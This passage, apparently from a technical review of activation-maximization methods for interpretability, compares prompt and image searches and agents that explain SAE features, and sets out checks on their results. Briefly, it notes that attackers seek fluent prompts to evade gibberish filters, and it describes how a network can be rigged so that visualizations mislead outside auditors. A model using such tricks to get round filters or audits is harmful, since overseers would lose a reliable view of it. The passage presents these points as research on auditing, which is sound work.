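For a single-word feature, it is simpler to try every token. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) put each of Gemma 2's 255,994 ordinary tokens after the start-of-text marker and recorded which ones activated the feature. Each input has two tokens, so the scan processes about 512,000 tokens. Scanning all pairs of tokens would take about 65 billion inputs, so this approach works only for short patterns or when the researcher can guess part of the context.

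### ADAPT: beam search followed by mixed swaps

Beam search explores widely but can't refine the middle of a prompt well. Gradient-suggested swaps can refine a prompt, but their results depend on the starting prompt. ADAPT (February 2026) runs the two methods in sequence.

1. Run three separate beam searches, with tokens added both at the end and in the middle.
2. Keep the best prompts found at any point, and record which beam search each came from.
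3. At each of 25 steps, choose at random between gradient-suggested swaps and logit swaps, and make new candidates from every prompt.
4. Reserve two places for each beam search's best prompts. Fill the other places with the candidates that improved most, up to a limit for each beam search.

The reserved places keep variants of one good prompt from taking over the population, as they tend to do in EPO. The fluency penalty starts near zero and rises along an S-shaped curve,

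λ_t = λ_max / (1 + exp[−s(t − t_mid)]),

where t is the step, t_mid is the step at which the penalty rises fastest, and s sets how sharply it rises. The search can therefore find the feature first and make the text more natural later. It can also leave a prompt unpenalized until its cross-entropy passes a threshold.

*ADAPT* compares the method with GCG, EPO and a simplified version of BEAST on 486 SAE features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. The features vary in how often they fire, how many different words activate them, and whether they respond to single tokens or longer passages. The main measure, the activation ratio, is relative activation with the best text on Neuronpedia as the baseline. A second measure is the rank the prompt would have among the top 15 texts there, from 1 if it beats all of them to 16 if it beats none.

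ADAPT found a stronger prompt than GCG for 70.4% of the features, EPO for 78.6%, and beam search for 84.0%. GCG did better than beam search in the early layers but slightly worse in the last ones. These two methods often failed on different features, which helps explain why combining them worked.

The comparison is less fair to EPO. EPO ran for 50 steps instead of the 300 that Thompson and colleagues used, and it divided its six prompts among different levels of fluency, while GCG improved six prompts independently and the comparison counted the best one. Both measures also ignore the fluency that EPO was designed to produce.

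An activation ratio above 1 is also easier to reach here than for images. According to Liu and colleagues, Neuronpedia's examples for these SAEs come from about 4.7 million tokens of text, less than a hundredth of the 500 million used as the comparison for EPO's "example" neuron.

ADAPT can search for text that activates two features together. The sum of the two activations can be high when only one feature is active, so ADAPT maximizes (f₁^0.1 + f₂^0.1)^10, where f₁ and f₂ are the activations. Two activations of 5 then score 5,120, while activations of 10 and 0 score 10. For a feature about Marvel films and another about magnets, the search found a prompt containing "Stark magnet", after the Marvel character Tony Stark. Some pairs can't be activated together, such as two features that each need a different word at the same position.

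### When the gradient estimate misleads

*ADAPT* also tests how well the gradient predicts which swaps will help. For 50 features, the researchers revisited prompts from earlier GCG runs and made 128 new candidates from each. Half used tokens from the 1,024 with the best gradient estimates, and half used tokens from the language model's predictions.

Successful swaps were spread almost evenly across the ranks of the gradient's shortlist, but the largest improvements came disproportionately from the top. The gradient estimate is therefore useful for finding an occasional large gain.

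The gradient also missed many good swaps. A large share of the successful candidates from the model's predictions had middling gradient estimates, and some had estimates near the bottom of the vocabulary. The tokens at the bottom were mostly punctuation and formatting. A search that uses only the gradient would rarely try these swaps, which is a good reason to mix in logit swaps.

GCG's result depends on chance even from the same starting prompt. On 50 features chosen to include many difficult ones, runs from the same prompt typically ended 0.20 apart in activation ratio. Starting from a prompt written by a language model led to a higher best activation than starting from random tokens in 62% of cases. However, the researchers chose these two prompts because they had done best and worst in the main comparison, so the test doesn't measure how much fluent starting text helps in general.

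They also questioned whether fluency matters. Attackers want fluent prompts partly to get past filters that detect gibberish, but a researcher studying a feature doesn't have to get past a filter. Adding a fluency penalty to GCG lowered its activations, and three people who rated the prompts for 60 features found them no easier to interpret at λ = 1. Prompts with higher activation were generally easier to interpret, with or without the penalty. The raters gave ADAPT's prompts the best scores, although one rater was an author of the paper. The results don't rule out a benefit from ADAPT's delayed penalty, because the GCG test applied the same penalty throughout.

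### ContextBench: strong activation with a limit on fluency

Fluent prompts are still useful for learning which ordinary texts activate a feature. *ContextBench* is a benchmark for this, with 205 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers chose the features by hand to cover the same three kinds of variation as the ADAPT features, and left out any that fire on more than 2% or less than 0.001% of tokens.

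The benchmark counts only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. Text with a very low value often repeats one word, and text with a high value is gibberish. The researchers chose the limits to match human-written text, but the upper limit is loose. A cross-entropy of 9 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 8,100 per token. It is also almost five standard deviations above the average that Thompson and colleagues measured, although they used a different model and shorter passages.

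The paper also introduces two versions of EPO that can change several tokens at once.

- **EPO-Assist** gives its current prompts to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, every 50 steps. GPT-4o sees them ranked by activation and writes more natural versions, along with some new ideas. It doesn't see a description of the feature.
- **EPO-Inpainting** finds the quarter of the tokens where the feature is most active, every 15 steps, and keeps them. It also keeps each of the other tokens with a 25% chance. LLaDA, a language model that can fill gaps using the words on both sides, then rewrites the rest.

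After each rewrite, the gradient-guided search continues from the new prompts. The table shows detailed results for 102 features from Gemma 2 2B. In the comparison with GPT-4o alone, GPT-4o received both Neuronpedia's description of the feature and the top examples.

| Method | Features with a prompt in the fluency range | Average activation ratio | Beat the dataset text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 75 | 0.45 | 17% |
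| GCG | 80 | 2.11 | 69% |
| EPO | 101 | 3.11 | 96% |
| EPO-Assist | 101 | 3.56 | 95% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 101 | 3.79 | 97% |

The win rates are more reliable than the averages. No dataset text should have a ratio above 1, since the denominator is supposed to be the highest activation in the dataset, but one has a ratio of 35.38. An error in the denominator would scale every method's ratio for a given feature by the same factor, so it wouldn't change which method won.

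EPO-Inpainting beat standard EPO on 60% of features, with a 95% confidence interval of 50.5% to 69.6%. EPO-Assist beat it on 57%, with an interval that includes 50%. The evidence that inpainting helps is modest, and the evidence that GPT-4o helps is weaker. Based on the paper's timings, LLaDA adds only about 3.5% to a run's computing time, and GPT-4o only about 13%.

GPT-4o did poorly alone partly because Neuronpedia's information was misleading. One feature's description misled GPT-4o, while the EPO searches found that the feature fires mostly on the number "1". For another feature, the dataset examples suggested that it responds to recent celebrities, but EPO got stronger activations from famous people of the past. A description based on a small sample can miss a pattern like this, and a language model that relies on it will write the wrong prompts.

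### Agents that revise an explanation

An agent, a program in which a language model proposes texts, reads the activations they produce, and decides what to try next, avoids this problem by testing its ideas. It needs the feature's activations but no gradients. LINE does something similar with phrases and images, but the agents for language models also write texts that should not activate the feature.

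*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, May 2026) describes InterpAgent. Its explanation loop works as follows.

1. Start from one or more hypotheses about what activates the feature, often based on its strongest dataset examples.
2. Write 12 texts that should activate the feature if the hypothesis is right, and 12 similar texts that should not.
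3. Run all 24 through the target model and record the activations.
4. Score the hypothesis on seven measures, such as how well the activations separate the two groups and how accurately a language model can use the hypothesis to tell them apart.
5. Revise the hypothesis to address its weakest scores, and repeat.

The first hypothesis for one feature was that it detects expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting. After testing, the best hypothesis was that it detects informal French phrasing in technical discussions, so the first had described the topic but missed the language. For another feature, explanations involving computer code and medical research scored about equally well, so InterpAgent reported that the feature may have more than one meaning.

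Marin-Llobet and Ferrando let the agent revise each hypothesis up to four times and then ranked all the versions. A revised version came first for 63.5% of features with GPT-4o mini as the agent's language model, 79.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 83.3% with Claude 4 Sonnet. They conclude that revision improves the original hypotheses.

These figures support that conclusion less strongly than they seem to. If the original and its four revisions were equally good, one of the revisions would rank first 80% of the time by chance. Gemini and Claude are close to 80%, and GPT-4o mini is well below it. Some runs may have stopped early with fewer revisions, which would lower the chance rate. Still, the results are better evidence for testing several hypotheses and keeping the best than for expecting each revision to be an improvement.

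In September, Liu and colleagues published a newer agent, DAFI, which explains both what activates a feature and how the feature affects the model's output. To find what activates a feature, DAFI can look up Neuronpedia's examples or scan the vocabulary as described above. It can also put each token into a short template that it chooses.

Templates were essential for one feature in layer 18, which no token activated alone. The agent tried 50,000 random tokens after the word "Despite", and four activated the feature. A scan of the full vocabulary after "Despite" found 39 that did, including "soundness", "flawless" and "reassurance". The feature seems to respond to something good that follows "Despite". A search that built up the prompt one word at a time would have had no score to guide it until the prompt contained both "Despite" and one of these tokens.

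For another feature, Neuronpedia's examples were mostly the English word "the". The vocabulary scan found "InThe", "inthe" and related forms in several other languages. The agent's best explanation was that the feature activates on Italian words that combine "in" and "the", such as "nel" and "nella".

DAFI tests an explanation with texts that should activate the feature and closely related ones that should not. If A is the share of the first group that activates it and B is the share of the second group that doesn't, the Input score is

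2AB / (A + B).

This is the harmonic mean, which stays low if either share is low. An explanation that is too broad might have A = 0.9 and B = 0.5, which gives a score of 0.64, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.7. The agent revises the explanation for up to ten rounds.

On 100 features from Gemma 2 2B, DAFI scored 91.4% and SAGE, an earlier agent, scored 78.3%. The test favors DAFI, because DAFI receives this score while revising and stops when both shares reach 0.8. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent from Anthropic, scored 94.0% on 25 features with no token limit, so a specialized agent isn't necessary for a high score. But it used 13.3 million tokens per feature, compared with DAFI's 758,000.

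### Whether language-model calls cost too much

*ADAPT* excludes search methods that call a commercial language model, on the grounds that they are too expensive for this task. An attacker may spend hours on one prompt that works in many situations, but a researcher needs a new search for every feature. The methods that *ADAPT* compares take about 80 seconds per run on a single GPU, so searching for all 16,384 features of an SAE would take about 15 days.

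Using a language model to write every prompt in the main loop would be too expensive, since EPO tests 76,800 prompts in a run. An agent makes far fewer calls: InterpAgent made 13 per feature with GPT-4o mini, which took about three minutes and cost $0.006. That is 34 times the cost of a one-shot explanation, but still only about $100 for 16,384 features. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando estimate that a frontier model would cost about $0.12 per feature. However, their estimate for GPT-4o mini by the same method is only a third of the cost they measured, so $0.40 may be more realistic for a frontier model.

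The objection applies more to DAFI. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, its 758,000 tokens per feature would cost $0.76, or about $12,400 for a full SAE. Part of that cost is for explaining the feature's effect on the output. The agent also saves notes on successful revisions and reuses them. On 100 features from another model, Qwen3-1.7B, these notes reduced token use by 14.5% and raised the Input score from 75.3% to 80.5%.

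The vocabulary scans run on the target model, so their compute is counted separately. For one feature, the first scan and an average share of the follow-up scans covered 595,000 token positions, 87% fewer than the 4.7 million in Neuronpedia's sample. But one pass through the sample covers every feature, while Liu and colleagues ran the follow-up scans separately for each feature that needed them. For all 100 features, the scans covered 86% more positions than the sample. Based on their figures, the scans and the sample would cover the same number of positions at about 51 features, although this depends on how many features are difficult. Only five of the 100 needed follow-up scans.

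For the money, an agent gives the researcher a written explanation and examples of texts that don't activate the feature. ADAPT returns only prompts, which someone still has to interpret. But the agents look for texts that match a hypothesis, not for the strongest possible activation. A token search could supply the first examples, and an agent could then explain them. For the feature that fires on "1", EPO's prompts would have given an agent better evidence than Neuronpedia's description. Neither InterpAgent nor DAFI starts from such prompts in its published tests.

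## Checking what a found input shows

A search returns its best input even when the scores were mostly noise or the generator supplied most of the picture. It makes sense to start with quick checks that the input really activates the target unit, then test whether it helps people predict what the unit will do.

### Measuring the winner again

Suppose a generation contains 40 images that all have a true score of 10, and each reading includes normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 5. The highest of 40 readings is on average 2.16 standard deviations above the mean, or about 10 + 2.16 × 5 = 20.8. The top image therefore seems about twice as good as the rest, although all 40 are equally good. Showing it again reveals the error, because its new readings average 10.

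Usually the images' true scores differ too. If their standard deviation is also 5, the top reading averages about 25.3, but the true score of the image that produced it averages about 17.6. Only half of that image's measured lead over the average image is real, because noise accounts for half of the variance in the readings.

Averaging 25 new readings leaves an uncertainty of about 1. The average should leave out the original reading, which is high partly because the search selected for high readings. Retesting several finalists and reporting the best average brings back some of this inflation. With five equally good images and ten new readings of each, the best average would be about 11.8 instead of the true 10. The reported score should therefore come from a fresh set of readings that wasn't used to pick the winner.

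Even in a network without noise, a found input can score differently later if the input itself has changed since the search. Saving an image in a compressed format can remove a faint pattern that produced most of the activation. A token search can end with a sequence that no typed text would produce, because the tokenizer would split the same characters differently. To catch these changes, the researcher should save the image or text, reload it and measure the activation again. Shifting an image by a few pixels and remeasuring shows whether the activation depends on an exact arrangement of pixels.

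### Repeating the search from different starts

A single run can stop at a minor peak. If each run has a 20% chance of reaching the highest peak, ten independent runs will all miss it 11% of the time, and getting that below 5% takes 14 runs. The true chance is unknown in advance, but the final scores offer a rough guide to whether more runs are worthwhile. If only one run in ten reaches the best score, there may be a higher peak that every run missed. More runs are less likely to help when most of them end with similar scores.

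The inputs from different runs need comparing, as well as their scores. Suppose five runs end with cat faces and five with the fronts of cars, all with similar activations. The unit may respond to two unrelated things, as some units do, or to something the images share, such as two round shapes side by side. Testing a plain drawing of two circles would help separate these explanations, and so would covering the eyes or headlights and measuring the activation again.

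### Photographs and random codes as baselines

The search should beat random codes from the same generator as well as the natural-image baseline. For example, with 3,000 queries each, the search might reach an activation of 40, random codes 38 and photographs 30. Most of the search's advantage over photographs would then come from the generator, since random codes do nearly as well.

Restarts and trial runs used to choose settings both count toward the query budget. If the reported image is the best of ten runs of 3,000 queries each, the baseline should be the best of 30,000 photographs.

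Noise also inflates the baseline, and the effect grows with the number of images in the baseline. With the same noise as before, the highest reading among 1,000 equally good photographs would be about 16 too high, compared with 11 among 40. The top photographs therefore need to be measured again, like the search's winner.

### Separating the unit from the generator

Repeating the search with a different generator gives some evidence of how much of the picture came from the first generator. If one generator produces a tiger and another a zebra, the unit probably responds to stripes. Agreement is more convincing when the generators were trained on different photographs, because generators trained on the same data are likely to share biases.

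The opposite comparison keeps the generator and changes the target. A pattern that appears for every target, like the patch that Ponce and colleagues found just right of center, probably comes from the generator. When a language model proposes the inputs, the equivalent checks are to replace it with another model and to give the original model random scores.

*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) presents MACO, a method that uses no learned generator. MACO represents an image as a sum of waves (Fourier coordinates), fixes the strength of each wave at its average in natural photographs, and searches only over the waves' positions. This gives the image a natural balance of coarse and fine detail without relying on what a generator has learned about how objects look. MACO uses gradients. A search using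 only scores could adjust the same positions, but it would have about as many numbers to search over as there are pixels.

They also ran the images through six other classifiers. When the target was FlexiViT, a vision transformer, these classifiers recognized the intended class in 64% to 96% of MACO's images, compared with 25% to 61% for the 2017 method of Olah and colleagues. Researchers with only black-box access can use this test because they can download public classifiers. An image that other networks recognize contains cues they share with the target. If they don't recognize the image, the search may have failed, or it may have found something peculiar to the target.

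The image with the higher activation isn't necessarily more informative. When Fel and colleagues removed the random crops and noise from MACO, the average class logit rose from about 5 to 11.7, but the images became less like photographs of the class.

### Searching where there should be no story

People and language models are good at finding meaning in ambiguous pictures, so a plausible description is weak evidence by itself. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) note in *Don't trust your eyes* that many saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a decision, failed simple sanity checks. We can test activation maximization in a similar way by running it on a network that has learned nothing.

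The researcher copies the target's architecture, fills it with random weights, and runs the same search with the same budget. Someone who doesn't know which images came from the trained network then describes what each unit seems to detect. An untrained network still responds to some colors and edges, and a generator may turn these into recognizable things. If the descriptions for the random network are as specific and confident as those for the trained one, the descriptions don't show what the trained network learned. A user of a commercial API can't randomize the company's weights, but can test the same search procedure on a public network.

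For class outputs, researchers can test their interpretation of an image by shuffling the class index, so that the program maximizes one class while they see the name of another. A blue image labeled "snorkel" might seem to show water, even if the program was maximizing "jay", a blue bird. A blind matching test measures how well people can identify the classes from the images. Given ten images and ten class names, someone who guesses will match one correctly on average, and will match four or more only about 2% of the time. Researchers should also withhold the class name from any language model that helps with the search, since it could write a convincing prompt from the name alone.

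### Whether the images help people predict activations

An input can pass all these checks and still be of little use to a person. One way to test whether it helps is to ask people to predict how the unit will respond to new images.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well people could use example images to predict what activates a channel in Inception V1, a convolutional classifier. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated a channel and nine that produced its lowest activations. They then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. The reference images were either photographs or synthetic images made with the gradient method of Olah and colleagues.

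In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs. Without any reference images, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Photographs also made them more confident and, on correct answers, about 3.7 seconds faster. A second experiment with 23 people also found photographs more helpful, and found no significant difference between experts and laypeople. Using channels that researchers had picked as especially easy to interpret made little difference.

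The photographs had an advantage because the test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to understand how networks respond to natural inputs. But synthetic images are supposed to be useful because they leave out incidental details, so they should help people judge which part of a photograph matters.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this with 323 online participants and two experts. They made two copies of a strongly activating photograph and covered a different square in each. One square reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. The table includes both studies.

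| Test | Synthetic images | Photographs | No reference images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two photographs, first experiment | 82% | 92% | Near 50% |
| The same, second experiment | 72% | 91% | Not tested |
| The same, with only one reference image | 64% | 73% | Not tested |
| Choose between two covered copies | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

Synthetic images helped people predict the effect of covering part of a photograph, but no more than reference photographs did. People were right 60% of the time without any reference images, probably because covering the main object often matters most. Reference images added only about seven percentage points.

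These tests used extreme images to make the task easy. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, extended the choice between two photographs to 767 units in nine networks. Reference photographs helped more than synthetic images for every network, and larger or newer networks were no easier to understand than Inception V1. For two of the networks, they replaced the most extreme test photographs with ones from around the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy then fell almost to chance with synthetic references, and it fell sharply with reference photographs too. A person who can recognize the images that most strongly activate a unit may therefore know little about how it responds to ordinary ones.

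Better visualization methods have addressed part of this criticism. Fel and colleagues gave 174 people a similar task with covered photographs, using class outputs from three networks. People did significantly better with MACO's images than with those of the 2017 method. The 2017 method's images did not help significantly more than having no reference images. But the study had no condition with natural reference images, so it can't show whether MACO's images help as much as natural ones. *VITAL* (2025) also reports that 58 participants found its images easier to understand than those from earlier methods.

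These percentages may not apply to images from a gradient-free search, because a generator can make images more natural and easier to recognize, and a limited number of evaluations may lead to lower activations. The experimental design still applies, and photographs are still needed as a baseline. In a small test with 100 independent two-choice trials, someone guessing would get 60 or more right only about 3% of the time.

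Another approach is to ask people to describe a feature in their own words. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) uses CLIP to score how well such descriptions match the images that the feature prefers. This tests whether people can describe what the images have in common, but an accurate description may not help them predict the feature's response to a new image.

### Visualizations that mislead

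Geirhos and colleagues showed that a network can behave normally on photographs while its visualizations show something unrelated. In one demonstration, they added a small circuit to Inception V1. Let F be the activation of a unit that responds to feathers, and D that of a unit that responds to donuts, with neither ever negative. An added classifier outputs E = 1 for photographs and E = 0 for optimized images. With a large constant k, the new unit computes

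A = max(0, F − k(1 − E)) + max(0, D − kE).

The donut term is zero for a photograph, so A equals F, and the feather term is zero for an optimized image, so A equals D. The unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but gradient ascent produces a donut. Geirhos and colleagues used this method to replace the visualizations of the whole output layer, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

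They also built a version without a classifier. It adds a second term to a unit's activation, with a threshold so high that no training photograph turns the term on. Optimized images usually produce much higher activations than photographs, so they cross the threshold, and the added term then determines what the image looks like. In one layer of a ResNet-50, all 512 units had nearly identical visualizations, while accuracy on photographs did not change.

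Both tricks could work against a gradient-free search. The high threshold takes effect once the search finds images that score higher than the photographs, which is normally a sign of success. The classifier would have to recognize images from the search's generator, but a model's owner could train it to do so if they knew the auditor's method. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualizations are not reliable enough for outside audits. An auditor with only black-box access is worse off because they can't inspect the network for such additions.

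Most networks have no hidden circuit, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered Inception V1. They compared how each layer responded to the optimized image for a class and to photographs of that class, using the rank correlation r between the two sets of activations. They then rescaled the result:

similarity = (r_optimized − r_different) / (r_same − r_different).

Here r_same is the average correlation between photographs of the same class, and r_different is the average between photographs of different classes. For example, if r_same is 0.5, r_different is 0.3, and the optimized image has a correlation of 0.32, the similarity is 0.1. A similarity of 1 means the network processes the optimized image as it does a photograph of the class, and 0 means the resemblance is no closer than between photographs of different classes.

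The score stayed near zero through roughly the first two-thirds of the network, then rose. A low score in the earliest layers may be harmless, since an image can show a cat without the textures of a real cat. But Geirhos and colleagues point out that the score was also low in middle layers that respond to parts of objects, where a good picture of a cat should resemble a photograph of one.

This result is for one network and one visualization method, and images from a generator might score higher. The test can be applied to any network whose internal activations the researcher can read, so it doesn't work through an API that returns only class scores. Passing the test doesn't prove that a visualization is good, because two images can activate similar units without showing what caused the target's response.

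Geirhos and colleagues also prove that knowing a function's highest and lowest points helps little in predicting the values in between. For x between 0 and 1, for example, x¹⁰ and x^0.1 are both lowest at x = 0, where they equal 0, and highest at x = 1, where they equal 1. At x = 0.5, however, they are about 0.001 and 0.93. Someone who knew only the extremes could not tell the functions apart. The best guaranteed prediction is halfway between the extremes, and this also holds for neural networks in general. Reliable prediction requires strong assumptions, such as that the function is a straight line with a single input.

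The proof applies however the researcher finds the extremes, so it covers gradient-free search. But it concerns guarantees, and people in Borowski and colleagues' experiments did predict activations better than chance. A search also records the scores of thousands of lower-scoring inputs. These scores give information about intermediate activations that the proof leaves out, although many of the inputs resemble the highest-scoring one. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to suggest hypotheses rather than confirm them, and always alongside other evidence, such as dataset examples.

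### Features that miss similar texts

A token search finds texts that activate an SAE feature, but it can't show which similar texts don't. If every strongly activating text is a harmful request, the feature might still respond to only a small subset of harmful requests.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define a feature's sensitivity as the share of texts similar to its activating texts that also activate it. They gave a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, 15 texts that activated the feature, asked it for ten similar texts, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. They didn't give the model a description of the feature, because a bad one could lead it to write the wrong texts.

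One study tested features from an SAE with about a million features, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer. These features looked clear from their examples but did not activate on many texts that seemed to belong.

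Some generated texts might have failed to activate their feature because they were poor imitations of the original examples. To check this, Tian and colleagues had people compare texts with the originals without knowing where the texts came from. People rated 79% of the failed texts as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of texts that did activate the feature. The test included only 62 failed texts, and one author helped with the ratings, but it suggests that poor imitation explains few of the failures.

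Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. One known cause of low sensitivity is that a narrow feature can activate in place of a broad one. For example, a mathematics feature may not activate on algebra if the SAE has a separate algebra feature. The results cover only fairly common features that still activate on short excerpts, a restriction that excluded 79% of the features sampled from the largest SAE.

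The same test works for a prompt found by search. A language model writes new texts with the same apparent meaning, and the researcher counts how many activate the feature. But ten texts give only a rough estimate. If five activate the feature, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%.

### Counterexamples to supposed reasoning features

A description can also be wrong because the feature responds to words that usually accompany a concept. Text in which a model reasons step by step often contains "wait" and "let's", so a feature that detects those words can look like a reasoning feature.

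Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested this in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each, they took the 100 features whose activation differed most between reasoning and ordinary text. They found the words and short phrases that activated each feature most strongly and inserted a few of them into ordinary text.

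The insertions raised activation in 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination. This count includes small effects, and Ma and colleagues used the strongest effect from several ways of inserting the words, which makes a positive result more likely. In the 14 combinations in their main results, 23% to 66% of the features showed a large effect, so a few words were often enough to activate a supposed reasoning feature.

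For features that passed this test, another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, looked for counterexamples.

1. It read the feature's strongest examples and proposed what the feature might detect.
2. It wrote texts that fit this pattern but contained no reasoning. One of these counted as a false positive if its activation was more than half of the highest activation on the original reasoning texts.
3. It paraphrased the original reasoning texts, keeping their meaning but changing their wording. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if its activation was below 5% of that maximum.
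4. It repeated the process for up to ten rounds, stopping early after three false positives and three false negatives.

The language model then judged whether each feature genuinely detected reasoning, and concluded that none of the 248 tested did. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

The counterexamples are stronger evidence than the verdicts, because Ma and colleagues measured the activations directly but used a language model to make the final judgment. Their definition of a reasoning feature is also strict, and a thorough search might find three exceptions to almost any description. The result is evidence against labeling these individual features as reasoning detectors. As Ma and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't rule out features that combine verbal cues with some aspect of reasoning, or reasoning spread across many features.

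They selected these features by comparing datasets, but the same kinds of counterexamples can test a label based on activation maximization. If a found prompt suggests that a feature detects apologies, the researcher can test the feature on a text that mentions "a sorry state of affairs" and on an apology that doesn't contain the word "sorry". InterpAgent and DAFI include such tests, but a token search needs them as a separate step.

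### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The winner scores much lower when measured again | It won partly through noise | Report only new readings |
| Runs from different starts reach very different scores | The search stops at minor peaks | Use more starts or a larger population |
| Runs reach similar scores with unrelated inputs | The unit has several preferred inputs, or they share a hidden feature | Test parts of each input separately |
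| Photographs or random codes score as well | The search adds little | Change the optimizer or budget, or use the photographs |
| The same pattern appears for every target | The generator produces it | Try another generator |
| An untrained network or wrong class name gives an equally good story | The interpreter supplies the meaning | Use blind descriptions and matching tests |
| People can't predict responses to new images | The found image is too extreme or hard to read | Add photographs with a range of activations |
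| Similar texts don't activate the feature | The description is too broad, or the feature has low sensitivity | Narrow the description and report the sensitivity |
| Unrelated texts with the same words activate the feature | The feature detects the words, not the concept | Revise the description and test it on new texts |
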